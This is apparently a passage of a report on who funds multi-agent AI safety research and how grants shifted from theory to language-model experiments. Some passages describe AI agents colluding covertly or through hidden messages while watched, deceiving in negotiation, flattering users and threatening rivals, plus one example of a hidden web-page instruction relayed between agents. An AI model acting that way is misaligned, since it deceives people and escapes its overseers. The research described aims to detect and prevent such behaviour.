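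Applicants could propose ways to measure traits that show up mainly in interaction, such as coerciveness, favouritism and "positional preferences", meaning a wish to be ahead of others. In the fishing game from the start of this report, a fine of more than 2 stops a company that wants only to earn as much as possible. Suppose instead that company A wants only to earn more than B. If B holds back, A's lead is 0 if it also holds back and 5 minus the fine if it overfishes, so the fine must exceed 5 to stop it. A regulator who misjudged this trait could set a fine that seems sufficient but doesn't stop A from overfishing.

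Schmidt Sciences also asked how single-agent faults change in a group. For example, agents may learn to please their users instead of helping them. A group of such agents could correct one another or reinforce the error, and researchers do not yet know which to expect. The funder also asked how to detect collusion in realistic settings and how failures spread through a network of agents.

These questions overlap with the June 2026 joint call, which Schmidt Sciences runs, so the same project could suit both. The agenda doesn't give a sum for each priority, and the share that interacting agents will receive is unknown. Schmidt Sciences also has a pilot programme on interacting agents. According to its *AI Agents*, the programme supports researchers at universities and nonprofits who study how agents communicate and coordinate, particularly in spontaneous encounters between agents with different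 incentives. This appears to be the pilot behind the GlossoGen platform.

The Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that supports work on emerging technologies and is a much smaller general funder than Open Philanthropy, made safe multi-agent scenarios one of four areas in a programme of about $5 million a year. An equal split would give the subject about $1.25 million, more than the Cooperative AI Foundation awarded in 2024. The institute also explicitly welcomes game theory, simulated games and research on avoiding collusion and deception, which gives theorists an option that Open Philanthropy did not.

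### The AI Safety Fund

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up the AI Safety Fund, worth a little over $10 million, in October 2023 with several philanthropic partners, including Schmidt Sciences and the investor Jaan Tallinn. The Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*, from April 2024, named three priorities for later rounds, which did not include interacting agents: identifying the risks of the most advanced models, assessing ways to address them, and putting those into practice.

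The fund came closer to multi-agent safety that December, with a request for research on AI agents. Projects could last up to a year and cost up to $500,000. According to the AI Safety Fund's *AI Agent Verification and Evaluation* (2024), the purpose was to make agents trustworthy enough to deploy, partly by better securing the protocols that manage interactions with them. Topics included persistent cryptographic identities for agents, which would make a bad reputation harder to shed, and unexpected behaviour in complex agents. No topic was specifically about agents with conflicting interests.

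The fund announced its awards on 11 December 2025, more than ten months after the deadline. The Meridian Institute, which had managed the fund, said in June that it was closing, and this may have caused some of the delay. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists 11 projects that share more than $5 million, chosen from over 100 proposals. The projects came from several requests for proposals, including ones on biosecurity and cybersecurity.

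Two of the 11 titles mention groups of agents. The Institute for Decentralized AI is working on decentralised oversight of multi-agent networks. It also has a tooling project in ARIA's Scaling Trust programme. The University of Toronto is studying how sanctions emerge and regulate groups of language-model agents. If each received the average amount, they got about $0.9 million together.

The Toronto project takes up an old puzzle about whether threats are credible. Suppose that in the fishing game company A can spend 1 to make B lose 3 after B has overfished. B would end up with 2 instead of the 3 it could have earned by holding back, so the threat should deter B if B believes it. But once B has overfished, A has earned nothing, and punishing B would leave A with −1. A purely selfish A would not carry out the threat in a single game, and B could predict this. People often punish cheats anyway,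 and finding out whether language models do requires experiments.

The fund promised that critics of its donors could still win grants, but since Meridian closed, the fund has been managed directly by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by the same four AI companies. This makes the fund's independence harder to trust, although its two multi-agent projects, one on oversight and the other on punishment, cover topics that may be uncomfortable for companies that sell agents. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund*, the little money left is reserved for narrow projects on urgent bottlenecks.

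### Academic awards from Google and Meta

Google gives awards to university researchers separately from its part in the joint call. Its published list of recipients includes 20 projects under AI for privacy, safety and security. One is "Towards Securing Multi-Agent LLM Systems", by Cristina Nita-Rotaru and Alina Oprea of Northeastern University. Others are about protecting agents from manipulation or securing their connections to outside tools, and many have little to do with agents. Google does not state the amounts of these awards.

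The emphasis on security makes commercial sense. A company might have one agent that reads web pages and another that pays invoices. An attacker who cannot reach the second agent could hide an instruction in a web page, and the first agent might pass it on as an ordinary request. Google's customers would want protection against this, so the project might have found a sponsor anyway and could have struggled to show "philanthropic fit" under the joint call.

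Meta was interested in mixed-motive situations earlier than most funders, but focused on those between people and AI. In November 2022 it announced Cicero, an AI system that played the board game Diplomacy well against people. Players of Diplomacy negotiate alliances, write their moves in secret and can break their promises. Meta AI's *Towards human-AI cooperation through natural language* (2022), a request for proposals based on the game, opened the same month and invited research on negotiation, on modelling what others think, and on AI safety. Applications closed in February 2023.

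Meta offered winning teams a dataset of more than 40,000 games that people had played online, with nearly 13 million messages. Meta said any funding would go to the researcher's institution but named no amount. The dataset may have been more useful to researchers than a modest grant, because it contains both what players promised and what they did. A team could use it to measure how often people keep their word when breaking it would benefit them, and compare language models with them.

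Meta's stated reason was that a Diplomacy player has to weigh conflicting objectives and put them into words, which makes the game a safe place to study whether an AI system follows human intentions. Cooperation between two AI agents with different owners was not the main aim. Diplomacy still had one advantage over the repeated prisoner's dilemma, because its players choose from a huge range of moves and messages instead of two options. Under the later rules of Open Philanthropy and the 2026 partners, a Diplomacy project would have to show that its results apply beyond the game.

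## Donors whose aim is to reduce conflict between AI systems

General funders such as Open Philanthropy worry mainly that people will lose control of AI systems. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a charity based in London, and Macroscopic Ventures, a Swiss nonprofit, also worry about what powerful AI systems might do if they threaten one another or fail to reach an agreement.

The Center does its own research and runs a small grant fund. It wants to reduce "s-risks", meaning risks of suffering on an astronomical scale. Its main concern, as Taylor explains in *Measurement Research Agenda*, is that advanced AI agents could create suffering deliberately during a conflict. A threat works only if it targets something the other side cares about, so if one AI system protects people's welfare, a rival seeking a concession from it has a reason to threaten people. Even if agents rarely carried out such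 threats, a single case could be catastrophic.

### Why agents can fight when neither wants to

Suppose the agents of two fishing companies are dividing a profit of 10. Each can demand 6 or settle for 4. If both demand 6, they fight, and each loses 10. An agent that settles gets 4 whatever its rival does. If an agent thinks its rival will demand 6 with probability *p*, demanding 6 earns it 6(1 − *p*) − 10*p*, or 6 − 16*p*, on average, which is more than 4 when *p* is below 1/8. So if each agent is 90% sure the other will settle, both demand 6 and they fight, although neither is spiteful or wants a fight.

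The Center's preferred remedy is the safe Pareto improvement, a change to the agents' bargaining strategies that leaves all of them better off, whatever their original strategies were. For example, the two companies could agree in advance that their agents will walk away with nothing instead of fighting. If the agents make the same demands as before, each company saves 10 whenever the agents would have fought. One version is the surrogate goal, in which a developer gives an agent an extra, harmless goal that it cares about as much as its real one, so that rivals threaten the harmless goal instead.

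But the agents may now demand more. Once a fight does them no harm, demanding 6 is worth 6(1 − *p*), where *p* is the risk of a fight. This is more than 4 whenever *p* is below 1/3. An agent that puts the risk at 20% would have settled for 4 under the old rule and now demands 6. In a 2026 post listed in its *Research*, the Center on Long-Term Risk analysed this incentive as one of three obstacles to these agreements.

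Researchers can do this kind of work without any AI system, and before 2023 the powerful agents that worried these donors did not exist.

### What the Center's fund paid for

The Center on Long-Term Risk's *CLR Fund* page lists 46 grants from 2018 to March 2026. The 28 made before 2023 total about $1.35 million. Roughly $870,000 of that went to work on conflict, cooperation and how agents should make decisions, and much of the rest supported students or research on wild animal suffering.

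| Work on conflict and cooperation, 2018 to 2022 | Approximate sum | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Game theory and decision theory | $290,000 | Nisan Stiennon, on what it means for agents to cooperate |
| Simulated bargaining | $251,000 | Michael Wellman's group at the University of Michigan |
| Graduate study of multi-agent reinforcement learning | $228,000 | Johannes Treutlein's master's degree in Toronto |
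| Catastrophe scenarios and AI races | $98,000 | Samuel Martin, on how conflict could lead to catastrophe |

Stiennon received $81,000 to spend a year proving theorems. The Center wanted agents that can cooperate with any other agent that is trying to cooperate, but found "trying to cooperate" hard to define. Suppose company A thinks an equal split of the 10 is fair, while company B, which has the larger fleet, thinks it deserves 7. If each refuses to accept less than what it thinks is fair, their demands add up to 12 and the talks fail, even though both could honestly say they were trying to cooperate.

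Wellman received the largest grant, for work that combines theory and experiment. In his method, empirical game-theoretic analysis, researchers simulate strategies playing against one another, use the results to fill in a table of payoffs, and then solve that table as a theorist would. The fund's managers disagreed about the merit of this research but decided it was "a bet worth taking", hoping it would draw attention to bargaining and give other researchers tools. So although the Center favoured theory in its early grants, well over half of the $870,000 went to other methods.

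The 18 grants since the start of 2023 total less than $300,000. Only two are clearly for experiments on language models: £9,000 to Timothy Chan for tests of how punitive models are, and $1,300 to Anders Cairns Woodruff for research on why models trained to misbehave in one narrow way start to misbehave in others. Theorists still received small sums, such as $15,277 to free Nathaniel Sauerberg from teaching so he could study safe Pareto improvements. The fund may not give money to the Center, so these grants don't show how the Center's own researchers changed direction.

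### The Center's turn to language models

The Center on Long-Term Risk had about 14 full-time staff in 2021, according to *CLR's Annual Report 2021* (2021), and conflict between AI systems was a main focus. It began testing language models in 2022 because, according to its *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2022* (2022), people who hope to influence advanced AI systems should get experience with existing ones. A funding shortfall that year led it to cut its 2023 budget by 30%, and staff took voluntary pay cuts.

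At the end of 2023 Clifton, then the Center's executive director, announced that the Center would write an agenda for experiments and hire people to work on it. He argued that to keep an AI system from becoming spiteful, people must be able to measure spite and know how training affects it. He was unsure how much the Center could learn from existing models about the systems that worried him, but wanted it to have practice before those systems arrived.

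Taylor's agenda describes the traits the Center wanted to measure. Spite is a preference for frustrating what others want, and vengefulness is spite toward those who have wronged the agent. Measuring these traits is harder than it sounds. In the fishing game from the start of this report, a penalty just above 2 deters overfishing. An agent that imposes a penalty of 3 is enforcing a rule, and one that imposes 50 is punitive, but a test that only counts how often agents punish would score them the same.

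Taylor also considered when this work would make a difference. If an AI system fully shares its operator's aims and the operator dislikes spite, the system has a reason to remove its own spite. An operator who wants a spiteful system won't adopt a method for removing spite. The research therefore matters most for systems that do not fully share anyone's aims, where developers might still be able to steer a few broad traits. Whether they could is uncertain, and Taylor thought the agenda was more valuable for building the Center's skills than for any direct product.

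In its *2025 Plans*, the Center on Long-Term Risk committed most of its research to experiments on language models. It thought AI companies and government institutes would have to adopt many of the promising remedies, so it wanted a reputation for work those organisations could recognise and join in. The Center considered studying how models behave in long interactions with one another, including negotiations, where agents could draw each other far from the conditions of their safety training. It chose instead to study how a model acquires a persona, or stable set of character traits.

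This choice matters for multi-agent safety because research on personas mostly studies one model at a time. By moving toward experiments, the Center moved partly away from studying groups of agents. A model with a kind persona could still end up in the fight over the 10, because neither agent in that fight was spiteful.

The Center on Long-Term Risk is testing whether training on constant-sum games gives AI agents a spiteful persona, with grants from the Cooperative AI Foundation and the Foresight Institute, according to its *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025). In these games the players' scores always add up to the same total, so an agent gains a point only when its rival loses one. Training therefore gives the same reward to a selfish agent, which wants to win points, and a spiteful agent, which wants its rival to lose them. Researchers can tell the two apart in a different game by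 letting each agent give up 1 point to make a rival lose 3, with no later benefit. A selfish agent refuses and a spiteful one accepts.

The Center's leadership changed at the same time. Clifton stepped down in January 2025, and Taylor left that August after six months as interim research director. Niels Warncke, who works on personas, now leads the experiments. The Center then sought $400,000 to help hire up to three more experimental researchers and one conceptual researcher.

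The Center still works on theory. In April 2026 it published a new agenda on safe Pareto improvements, which includes tests on language models, such as whether a model will make commitments that rule out these agreements. But according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Summer Update 2026* (2026), six of the eight fellows in that summer's programme worked on personas and only one on safe Pareto improvements. The Center said a lack of staff was holding back its work on bargaining.

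### Macroscopic Ventures

Macroscopic is much larger. It is the main donor to the Cooperative AI Foundation and also supports the Center. Its grants came to around $30 million in 2025, according to EA Forum's *Macroscopic Ventures* entry, and about $10 million in 2024, according to the grants directory Granted AI. These figures would mean that its giving tripled in a year, but the directory is a weak source. According to the directory, Macroscopic plans to distribute up to $100 million in grants, whereas Macroscopic wrote in a job advertisement that the $100 million covers both grants and investments.

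According to earlier versions of the EA Forum entry, the organisation had about $45 million in late 2020, about $550 million by September 2021, mostly in assets that were hard to sell, and about $200 million in July 2022. It was an early investor in Anthropic. If it still owns those shares, they may help explain why it expects to spend much more in future. They would also give it a conflict of interest similar to Google's in the joint call, because Anthropic sells AI agents.

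Besides conflict, Macroscopic funds work on AI governance, the welfare of AI systems, animal welfare, and the danger from malevolent or fanatical people. Its current commitment to the Cooperative AI Foundation averages $2.85 million a year. The $3.0 million instalment in 2024 would have been about 30% of that year's grants if the $10 million figure is right, and an average instalment in 2025 would have been less than 10% of that year's. Unless Macroscopic made other large grants on conflict that it did not announce, most of the growth in its grants went to other causes.

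Its clearest support for theory, the $3 million for Conitzer's laboratory at Carnegie Mellon, grew out of a small circle of researchers. Conitzer wrote the original paper on safe Pareto improvements with Caspar Oesterheld, who had done much of the conceptual work at the Center. The Center's fund then gave Oesterheld $100,000 for his doctorate, partly because it expected him to move to the new laboratory. Clifton went from running the Center to making grants at Macroscopic. These donors can act quickly on shared ideas, but a theorist who convinces none of them has few other places to apply.

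In December 2023, the EA Forum entry on the organisation listed game theory, decision theory, and peace and conflict studies among the fields it supported. The 2026 entry lists problems instead, starting with existential risks from conflict, and gives cooperative AI as an example of how to reduce those risks. Experimental work could fit the newer description as easily as theoretical work.

### The Foresight Institute and other small grantmakers

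Staff at the Foresight Institute, by contrast, argue that its money should strengthen people and the institutions through which people and AI systems cooperate, because many funders already fund work on aligning AI systems. In its call on safe multi-agent scenarios, the institute asked for prototypes, such as agents that find and enforce mutually beneficial deals, or that detect and punish deception.

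The Foresight Institute has funded a wide range of projects. It describes one that tests whether AI agents can collude through hidden messages while others watch them, and how they exploit each other in negotiations. Another uses a theory of how organisms act under uncertainty to model groups of agents with limited reasoning. A third improves the software for Intelligence Rising, a role-playing workshop in which officials and executives explore how advanced AI might develop. The institute doesn't publish how much each project received. The Cooperative AI Foundation is among the recipients, so adding up the two organisations' budgets could count some money twice.

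This funding may be shrinking. The Foresight Institute's *Secure AI Grant* page warned that the programme was changing focus and would fund only a few exceptional projects in its third-quarter round. The listing site fundsforNGOs puts the 2026 programme at about $3 million a year, down from $5 million, with grants of $10,000 to $100,000. Grants of that size suit theoretical work or small experiments better than large simulated markets. Interacting agents are still a priority, since the institute's *Coordination and accountability* call covers how people and AI agents can monitor each other and cooperate.

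The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which makes recommendations to the investor Jaan Tallinn, is much bigger but less specialised. The totals in its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) add up to about $34 million. The fund sorted applications by whether they targeted "fairness" or "freedom", so the totals do not show how much went to multi-agent safety. It does support the Center on Long-Term Risk, according to the center's *About us* page.

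The Long-Term Future Fund makes grants to individuals and small groups. Its AI grants include $200,000 for computing at David Krueger's laboratory in Cambridge. The related ARM Fund, which lists these grants, describes the laboratory's subject only as deep learning and AI alignment. Some of the computing may have served multi-agent safety research, since Krueger co-wrote an early research agenda that covered the topic.

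### What private grantmaking hides

Macroscopic appears to publish no calls for proposals. The Center's fund accepts applications at any time but does not issue calls with detailed research questions. Neither funder therefore has an equivalent of the Cooperative AI Foundation's 2025 rules, which show when that foundation began to ask theorists how their results would generalise.

Most of Macroscopic's known grants on conflict support whole organisations, which makes the balance between theory and experiment even harder to see. A general grant to the Center would have paid mostly for theory in 2021 and would pay mostly for experiments on language models in 2026, but the donor's records could look the same for both.

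Counting only the Center's publications would underestimate how much theory its donors paid for. Of the 15 outputs it lists for 2026, nine concern personas and six concern safe Pareto improvements. But the Center keeps much of its research private because it thinks drawing attention to s-risks could do harm. In 2023, it published little of its work on bargaining and on how agents might race to commit themselves to threats.

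## What the Cooperative AI Foundation's award lists show

The Cooperative AI Foundation is the only funder devoted to multi-agent safety that publishes the recipient, amount and purpose of its grants. Its two lists, last updated on 19 December 2024 and 22 July 2025, contain 17 grants worth about $3.69 million, about a quarter of the $15 million the charity was founded with. Language models appear in none of the first nine grant descriptions and four of the last eight.

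The count here stops at July 2025, so it may miss later awards. According to its blog, the Cooperative AI Foundation has a newer version of its list, dated 20 April 2026.

### The 17 grants by method

The table lists one main method for each grant, the one most likely to produce the project's main results, judging by the foundation's description. Theory covers definitions, proofs and algorithms. Human studies collect data from people, and policy work informs officials. If a description gives equal weight to language models and another method, the grant counts under language models, which raises the total for that category. In doubtful cases, the other plausible method appears in brackets.

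The Cooperative AI Foundation published the first 12 grants on its original list and added the last five in July 2025. The dollar figures use rough average 2024 exchange rates of $1.28 to the pound, $1.08 to the euro and $0.095 to the Swedish krona.

| Project | Recipient | Years | Sum | Main method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foundations of Cooperative AI Lab | Conitzer, Carnegie Mellon | 2021–25 | $500,000 | Theory |
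| Machine learning in multi-agent settings | Foerster and Schroeder de Witt, Oxford | 2021–23 | £166,370 ($213,000) | Reinforcement learning |
| Melting Pot contest | Hadfield-Menell, MIT | 2023–24 | $134,175 | Reinforcement learning |
| Scaling opponent shaping | Khan, University College London | 2023 | £10,000 ($13,000) | Reinforcement learning |
| Intention in cooperative AI | Halpern, Cornell | 2023–25 | $123,682 | Theory |
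| Collective cooperative intelligence | Barfuss, Bonn | 2023–25 | €172,000 ($186,000) | Reinforcement learning (theory) |
| Robust cooperative AI systems | Gerstgrasser and Parkes, Harvard | 2024 | $140,000 | Reinforcement learning (theory) |
| Policy aggregation | Procaccia, Harvard | 2024–25 | $233,264 | Theory |
| Explaining actions by simulation | Gerstenberg and Sadigh, Stanford | 2024–25 | $500,000 | Human studies |
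| Negotiation in language models | Jaques, Washington, and Levine, Berkeley | 2023–25 | $450,000 | Language models |
| Measuring cooperation among competing algorithms | Chakraborty and Wellman, Michigan | 2024–26 | $347,424 | Language models (reinforcement learning) |
| Emergent norms | Kleiman-Weiner, Washington | 2024–26 | $293,574 | Language models |
| Adapting to new teams | Vinitsky, New York University | 2024–25 | $150,974 | Reinforcement learning (language models) |
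| Other-regarding goals | Taylor, Center on Long-Term Risk | 2025–26 | £74,344 ($95,000) | Language models |
| Coercive capabilities | Hatz, Uppsala | 2025–26 | SEK 639,830 ($61,000) | Language models (theory) |
| Humanitarian negotiation | Doshi-Velez, Harvard | 2024–27 | $213,707 | Reinforcement learning (language models) |
| AI agents and international peace | Stockholm International Peace Research Institute | 2025 | SEK 373,000 ($35,000) | Policy |

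The totals show a clear change between the first nine grants and the last eight.

| Main method | First nine | Last eight | Share of all money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory | 3 grants, $0.86m | None | 23% |
| Reinforcement learning | 5 grants, $0.69m | 2 grants, $0.36m | 28% |
| Language models | None | 5 grants, $1.25m | 34% |
| Human studies | 1 grant, $0.50m | None | 14% |
| Policy | None | 1 grant, $0.04m | 1% |

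Theoretical research received 42% of the money in the first nine grants and none in the last eight, where 76% went to research on language models. But the sample is only 17 grants, and two $500,000 awards, to Carnegie Mellon and Stanford, make up 27% of the total.

### What the early projects studied

The theory grants covered more than game theory. Joseph Halpern's project at Cornell aims to define intention in a way that applies to groups as well as individuals. It also aims to find ways for agents to signal their intentions, and to reward or punish one another for how reliable those signals are.

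Ariel Procaccia's project at Harvard studies how an AI system should act on behalf of several people who want different things. One of his two approaches is to choose the option with the highest product of everyone's benefits, known as Nash welfare. For example, if option X gives Ann 9 and Ben 1, and option Y gives each of them 4, X has the higher sum, 10 to 8, but Y has the higher product, 16 to 9. If Ben reports his benefits on a scale ten times larger, Y has the higher sum, 44 to 19, and still has the higher product, 160 to 90. Nash welfare therefore doesn't require comparing how strongly Ann and Ben feel. The other approach, voting, avoids the same comparison by using only each person's ranking of the options.

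In the Stanford project, people judge whether one agent helped or hindered another, and researchers build computer models that predict those judgments. For example, a model can simulate what would have happened without the helper. People may give the helper less credit if the other agent would have reached its goal anyway. The researchers also simulate increasingly capable agents, but human judgments are their main evidence, so the project counts as a human study.

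### How much the doubtful cases matter

Five of the last eight grants are hard to classify:

- The Michigan project covers agents trained by reinforcement learning as well as language-model agents.
- The Center on Long-Term Risk's grant is for work on "a model" and its training data. The Center mostly experiments on language models, so it almost certainly means those.
- The Uppsala project aims to measure coercive capabilities in AI systems. Nowadays this probably means testing language models, but the work may be largely conceptual.
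- The New York University project trains an agent to adapt quickly to unfamiliar partners, and will test it in a game called Welfare Diplomacy. One of the foundation's PhD fellows, who worked on that game, calls it a benchmark for language-model cooperation.
- The Harvard negotiation project uses reinforcement learning to find strategies for building coalitions, language models to extract information from case files, and teams of real negotiators to test the result.

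On a strict count, only two grants are mainly about language models, the projects on negotiation and emergent norms, and they account for 20% of the money. Including all five doubtful cases raises the total to seven grants and 44% of the money. Counting only the grants in which the foundation names language models gives four grants and 35%. None of these counts includes any of the first nine grants.

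The share for theory is also uncertain. The Bonn project studies mathematically how large groups of learning agents come to cooperate. Matthias Gerstgrasser and David Parkes aim to improve both theory and training methods for games in which a leader commits to a strategy before the others choose, as a regulator does by announcing a fine before the fishing season. Counting both projects as theory would raise its share from 23% to 32%. Of the last eight grants, only the $61,000 Uppsala project could count as theory.

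### Three grants that show the change

A $500,000 award supports Vincent Conitzer's new laboratory at Carnegie Mellon rather than a single experiment. The laboratory researches game theory and decision theory for AI agents, and its theorists can study kinds of agents that nobody has built yet. It also runs workshops, online seminars and a visitor programme.

The laboratory now works on language models too. *Coopshift* (2026), which Conitzer co-wrote, studies how post-training affects cooperation in language models and acknowledges the foundation's support. In September 2026 Emanuel Tewolde, a student of Conitzer's and one of the foundation's PhD fellows, published *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, which introduces a framework for comparing ways to sustain cooperation among language-model agents.

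It isn't clear whether the 2021 grant paid for any of this, because the foundation lists it as ending in 2025 and also supports Tewolde separately. Counting the whole grant under language models would raise their share of the money from 34% to 47% and reduce theory's to 10%. That overstates the change, since the laboratory spent years on theory, but it shows how much the shares depend on how one award is classified.

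Natasha Jaques and Sergey Levine received $450,000 to study what language models can do and tend to do in negotiations. They planned a benchmark that measures negotiation, deception, modelling of other agents and moral reasoning in conversations between models and people.

A hypothetical sale shows why these skills need separate measures. A model sells a boat for an owner who will accept £8,000 to a buyer who will pay up to £10,000. If the model gets £9,800, it may have worked out the buyer's limit from the conversation or invented a rival bidder. A benchmark that records only the price would score both the same. The foundation hoped that understanding these skills would improve cooperation and help people defend against models that deceive or coerce.

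Mia Taylor's project, "Other-Regarding Goals", is about how a model comes to care about what happens to others, including wanting them to do badly. Constant-sum games reward selfish and spiteful agents equally. Taylor hypothesises that a model may be more likely to become spiteful under such a reward if its earlier training data contained many examples of spiteful behaviour.

Researchers could test this by training two copies of a model on the same games after giving only one of them extra text about spiteful characters. If only that copy becomes spiteful, developers could reduce the risk by changing the data even if they had to keep the games.

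The £74,344 grant is much smaller than the other two, but its results could apply directly to how companies train models. Conitzer's laboratory was set up to study how ideal agents should behave, while Jaques and Levine measure existing models and Taylor looks for the causes of one trait.

### The change began before the 2025 rules

The Cooperative AI Foundation approved the first language-model grant, a negotiation project at Berkeley, in 2023. It named Berkeley among that year's recipients, and the project is the only listed grant that went there. The approval came within about a year of ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and before the foundation received any applications under the broad call of December 2023. The 2025 call's emphasis on testing advanced AI systems therefore cannot explain this grant.

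The foundation has not said which three projects won the £657,000 it awarded under that call. The five grants on the July 2025 list total about £434,000, so at least one winner must be on the earlier list or unpublished. The Michigan project, the emergent norms project and the Harvard negotiation project total about £668,000, within 2% of the amount awarded, but the match could be a coincidence because the exchange rates and approval dates are uncertain. If these are the winners, all three proposed using language models when the rules did not favour that method.

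### Fellowships for PhD students

The award lists leave out much of the Cooperative AI Foundation's spending. According to the foundation's figures, the grants it approved were equal to 77% of its expenditure in 2023 but only 38% in 2024. The rest went on staff, events and other activities. These shares are rough because the foundation records some grants only after the recipients meet certain conditions.

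The omissions affect the list's balance between methods. It includes the $134,175 grant for the Melting Pot Contest, which used reinforcement learning, but not the 2024 Concordia Contest, which used language-model agents.

The PhD fellowships are the largest programme outside the grants. The foundation accepted 16 students in the first cohort and 14 in the second. The accounts give 150 applications for the first cohort, but the foundation's *Announcing the 2025 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows* gives 177. *Announcing the 2026 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows* reports 240 applications for the second cohort, a 35% increase, which is consistent with 177 but not 150. Using the 177 figure, the acceptance rate was about 9% for the first cohort and 6% for the second.

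The fellows' short biographies allow a rough count of their main interests. Biographies often describe past work, so the count is weaker evidence than the grant descriptions.

| Main interest | 2025 cohort | 2026 cohort |
|---|---|---|
| Language models | 5 | 4 |
| Reinforcement learning | 5 | 2 |
| Theory | 4 | 3 |
| How people and AI make decisions together | 1 | 3 |
| Unclear | 1 | 2 |

The mix of topics differs from that of the grants. Language models account for a little under a third of both cohorts, and theory for about a quarter of the first and a fifth of the second. Reinforcement learning's share fell the most, and the gains were mainly in studies of people. Kiriaki Fragkia of Carnegie Mellon, a student in the second cohort, works on learning theory and algorithmic game theory, while Prerna Ravi of MIT studies how AI can help groups deliberate.

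The foundation may still have theorists among its fellows because it judges students partly on long-term promise, whereas grant applicants have to justify one project. The difference between fellows and grant recipients may also shrink as students change direction. In early 2025 Tewolde described his field as algorithmic game theory and reinforcement learning, with language models only implied in a list of tools, but by September 2026 he was testing language-model agents. The foundation highlighted two second-cohort projects on collusion between AI agents. One searches AI models for the circuits that let them coordinate covertly, and the other uses "honeypot" agents, which tempt other agents to collude so that overseers can catch them.

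Nine of the 30 fellows had a supervisor who had received one of the 17 grants, two of them at Conitzer's laboratory. Another fellow, Chandler Smith, worked for the foundation as a research engineer. This overlap is unsurprising in a small field, but it means that the fellowships partly reinforce the foundation's choices of grants.

The Cooperative AI Foundation offered the first cohort's fully funded students up to $40,000 a year for living expenses, plus tuition if needed, for up to three years. Eight students receiving the maximum for three years would cost $960,000 before tuition, more than all the 2024 research grants combined. The actual cost is probably much lower, because the foundation only tops up what a student already receives from other sources.

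The programme seems to have become cheaper since. In the second cohort, the foundation gave this money only to "Scholars" ranked in the top 1% of applicants, which suggests two or three students. The *2027 Cooperative AI PhD Fellowship*, open until 20 December 2026, offers money for computing, conferences and wellbeing, and its summary does not mention living expenses. The new terms may slightly favour students who run experiments over those who prove theorems, because computing money is more useful to them.

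### Partnerships with training programmes

The foundation also pays for places on other organisations' programmes. PIBBSS, a fellowship that brings researchers from other disciplines into AI safety, announced a cooperative AI track for up to six fellows in 2025 with the foundation's support. MATS, which pairs new researchers with experienced mentors, received $34,147 for two scholars.

The Cooperative AI Foundation's *A Look At Our Recent Partnerships To Support Early-Career Researchers* describes three projects from these programmes, all of them on language models:

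- Aron Vallinder, on the PIBBSS track, studied when norms of cooperation develop and persist in populations of language-model agents that play economic games.
- Jinyeop Song, a MATS scholar, developed a way to measure how much power a language-model agent has in its environment.
- Zora Che, also at MATS, studied how well language models judge their own knowledge and predict what other models know.

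These programmes last months instead of years, and newcomers can start testing ready-made models quickly, so a tilt toward language models is unsurprising. In 2026 the foundation also supported a fellowship in Cape Town run by AI Safety South Africa.

The partnerships hardly affect the funding total, since the MATS grant is less than 1% of the total for the 17 grants. Che is also one of the PhD fellows, so adding up the foundation's programmes would count her twice. But the partnerships help explain where the next applicants will come from. If newcomers train mainly on language models, the foundation will probably receive more proposals to study them in later years, whatever its rules.

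### Rejected and unpublished projects

The award lists cannot show whether the foundation came to prefer language-model projects or applicants proposed them more often. For example, if 10% of good proposals used language models in 2022 and 60% did in 2024, a foundation that ignored method would give language-model projects about the same shares of its grants in those years, even though its preferences had not changed.

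Separating the two explanations would require success rates for each method, but the foundation has not published a breakdown of its applications by method. The first language-model award came before the stricter rules, which is consistent with a shift among applicants but doesn't rule out a preference among reviewers.

The lists also omit the four unpublished grants of 2025. Grants mainly about language models would make up 5 of 21 (24%) if none of the four is on that subject, and 9 of 21 (43%) if all four are. These four matter because they are probably the largest group of grants made under the 2025 rules. Of the 17 published grants, only the three that began in 2025 are likely to date from that year, and together they are worth $191,000.

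## What the funded theory and experiments found

The Cooperative AI Foundation's early funding supported game theory, a contest for trained agents and several experiments on language models. Most of the experiments tested models that newer ones have since replaced. The theory becomes outdated more slowly, but it applies only to agents that meet its assumptions.

### How simulation can make trust possible

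Vincent Conitzer's laboratory at Carnegie Mellon, which received one of the foundation's first two grants, studies situations that only AI agents can get into. For example, anyone who has an agent's code can run a copy to see what it will do, which is impossible with a human partner. In *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023) worked out when such simulation helps the two sides cooperate. They thank the Cooperative AI Foundation, its donor Polaris Ventures and the investor Jaan Tallinn's donor-advised fund.

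In the main example, Alice is considering letting an AI assistant from a company called Bobble manage her $100,000 in savings. If she trusts Bobble and it cooperates, they split a profit of $50,000. But Bobble could instruct the AI to fake a malfunction and take the whole $150,000. Alice can also pay a programmer $7,000 to simulate the AI, and then trust Bobble only if the simulated AI cooperates. The table gives the payoffs in thousands of dollars, with Alice's first.

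| | Bobble cooperates | Bobble cheats |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice trusts Bobble** | 25, 25 | −100, 150 |
| **Alice walks away** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **Alice simulates the AI first** | 18, 25 | −7, 0 |

If Alice could not simulate the AI, Bobble, she would expect it to cheat, because once she trusted it, it would earn 150 by cheating and 25 by cooperating. She would walk away, and both would get nothing.

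Now suppose Alice can simulate the AI and Bobble cheats 7% of the time. Trusting Bobble blindly earns Alice 0.93 × 25 − 0.07 × 100, or 16.25 on average. Simulating first earns her 0.93 × 25 − 7, which is also 16.25. Since both earn the same, she can simulate five times out of six and trust blindly otherwise. Bobble earns 25 by cooperating. If it cheats, it earns 150 in the one case out of six when Alice doesn't simulate, which also averages 25. Neither side can gain by changing its strategy, so this is an equilibrium. It leaves Alice $16,250 and Bobble $25,000 better off than no deal.

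Some cheating has to remain. If Bobble never cheated, Alice would stop paying for simulations, and then Bobble would have every reason to cheat.

If the price of a simulation falls from $7,000 to $1,000, Alice doesn't simulate more often. She still simulates five times out of six, because at that rate Bobble gains nothing by cheating more. But Bobble cheats less, only 1% of the time, and Alice's average gain rises to $23,750. At a price of $20,000 her gain is zero, and above that there is no deal.

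Distrust can also persist. If Alice believes that Bobble cheats more than 72% of the time, a simulation isn't worth even $7,000 to her, so she walks away without learning whether she was right.

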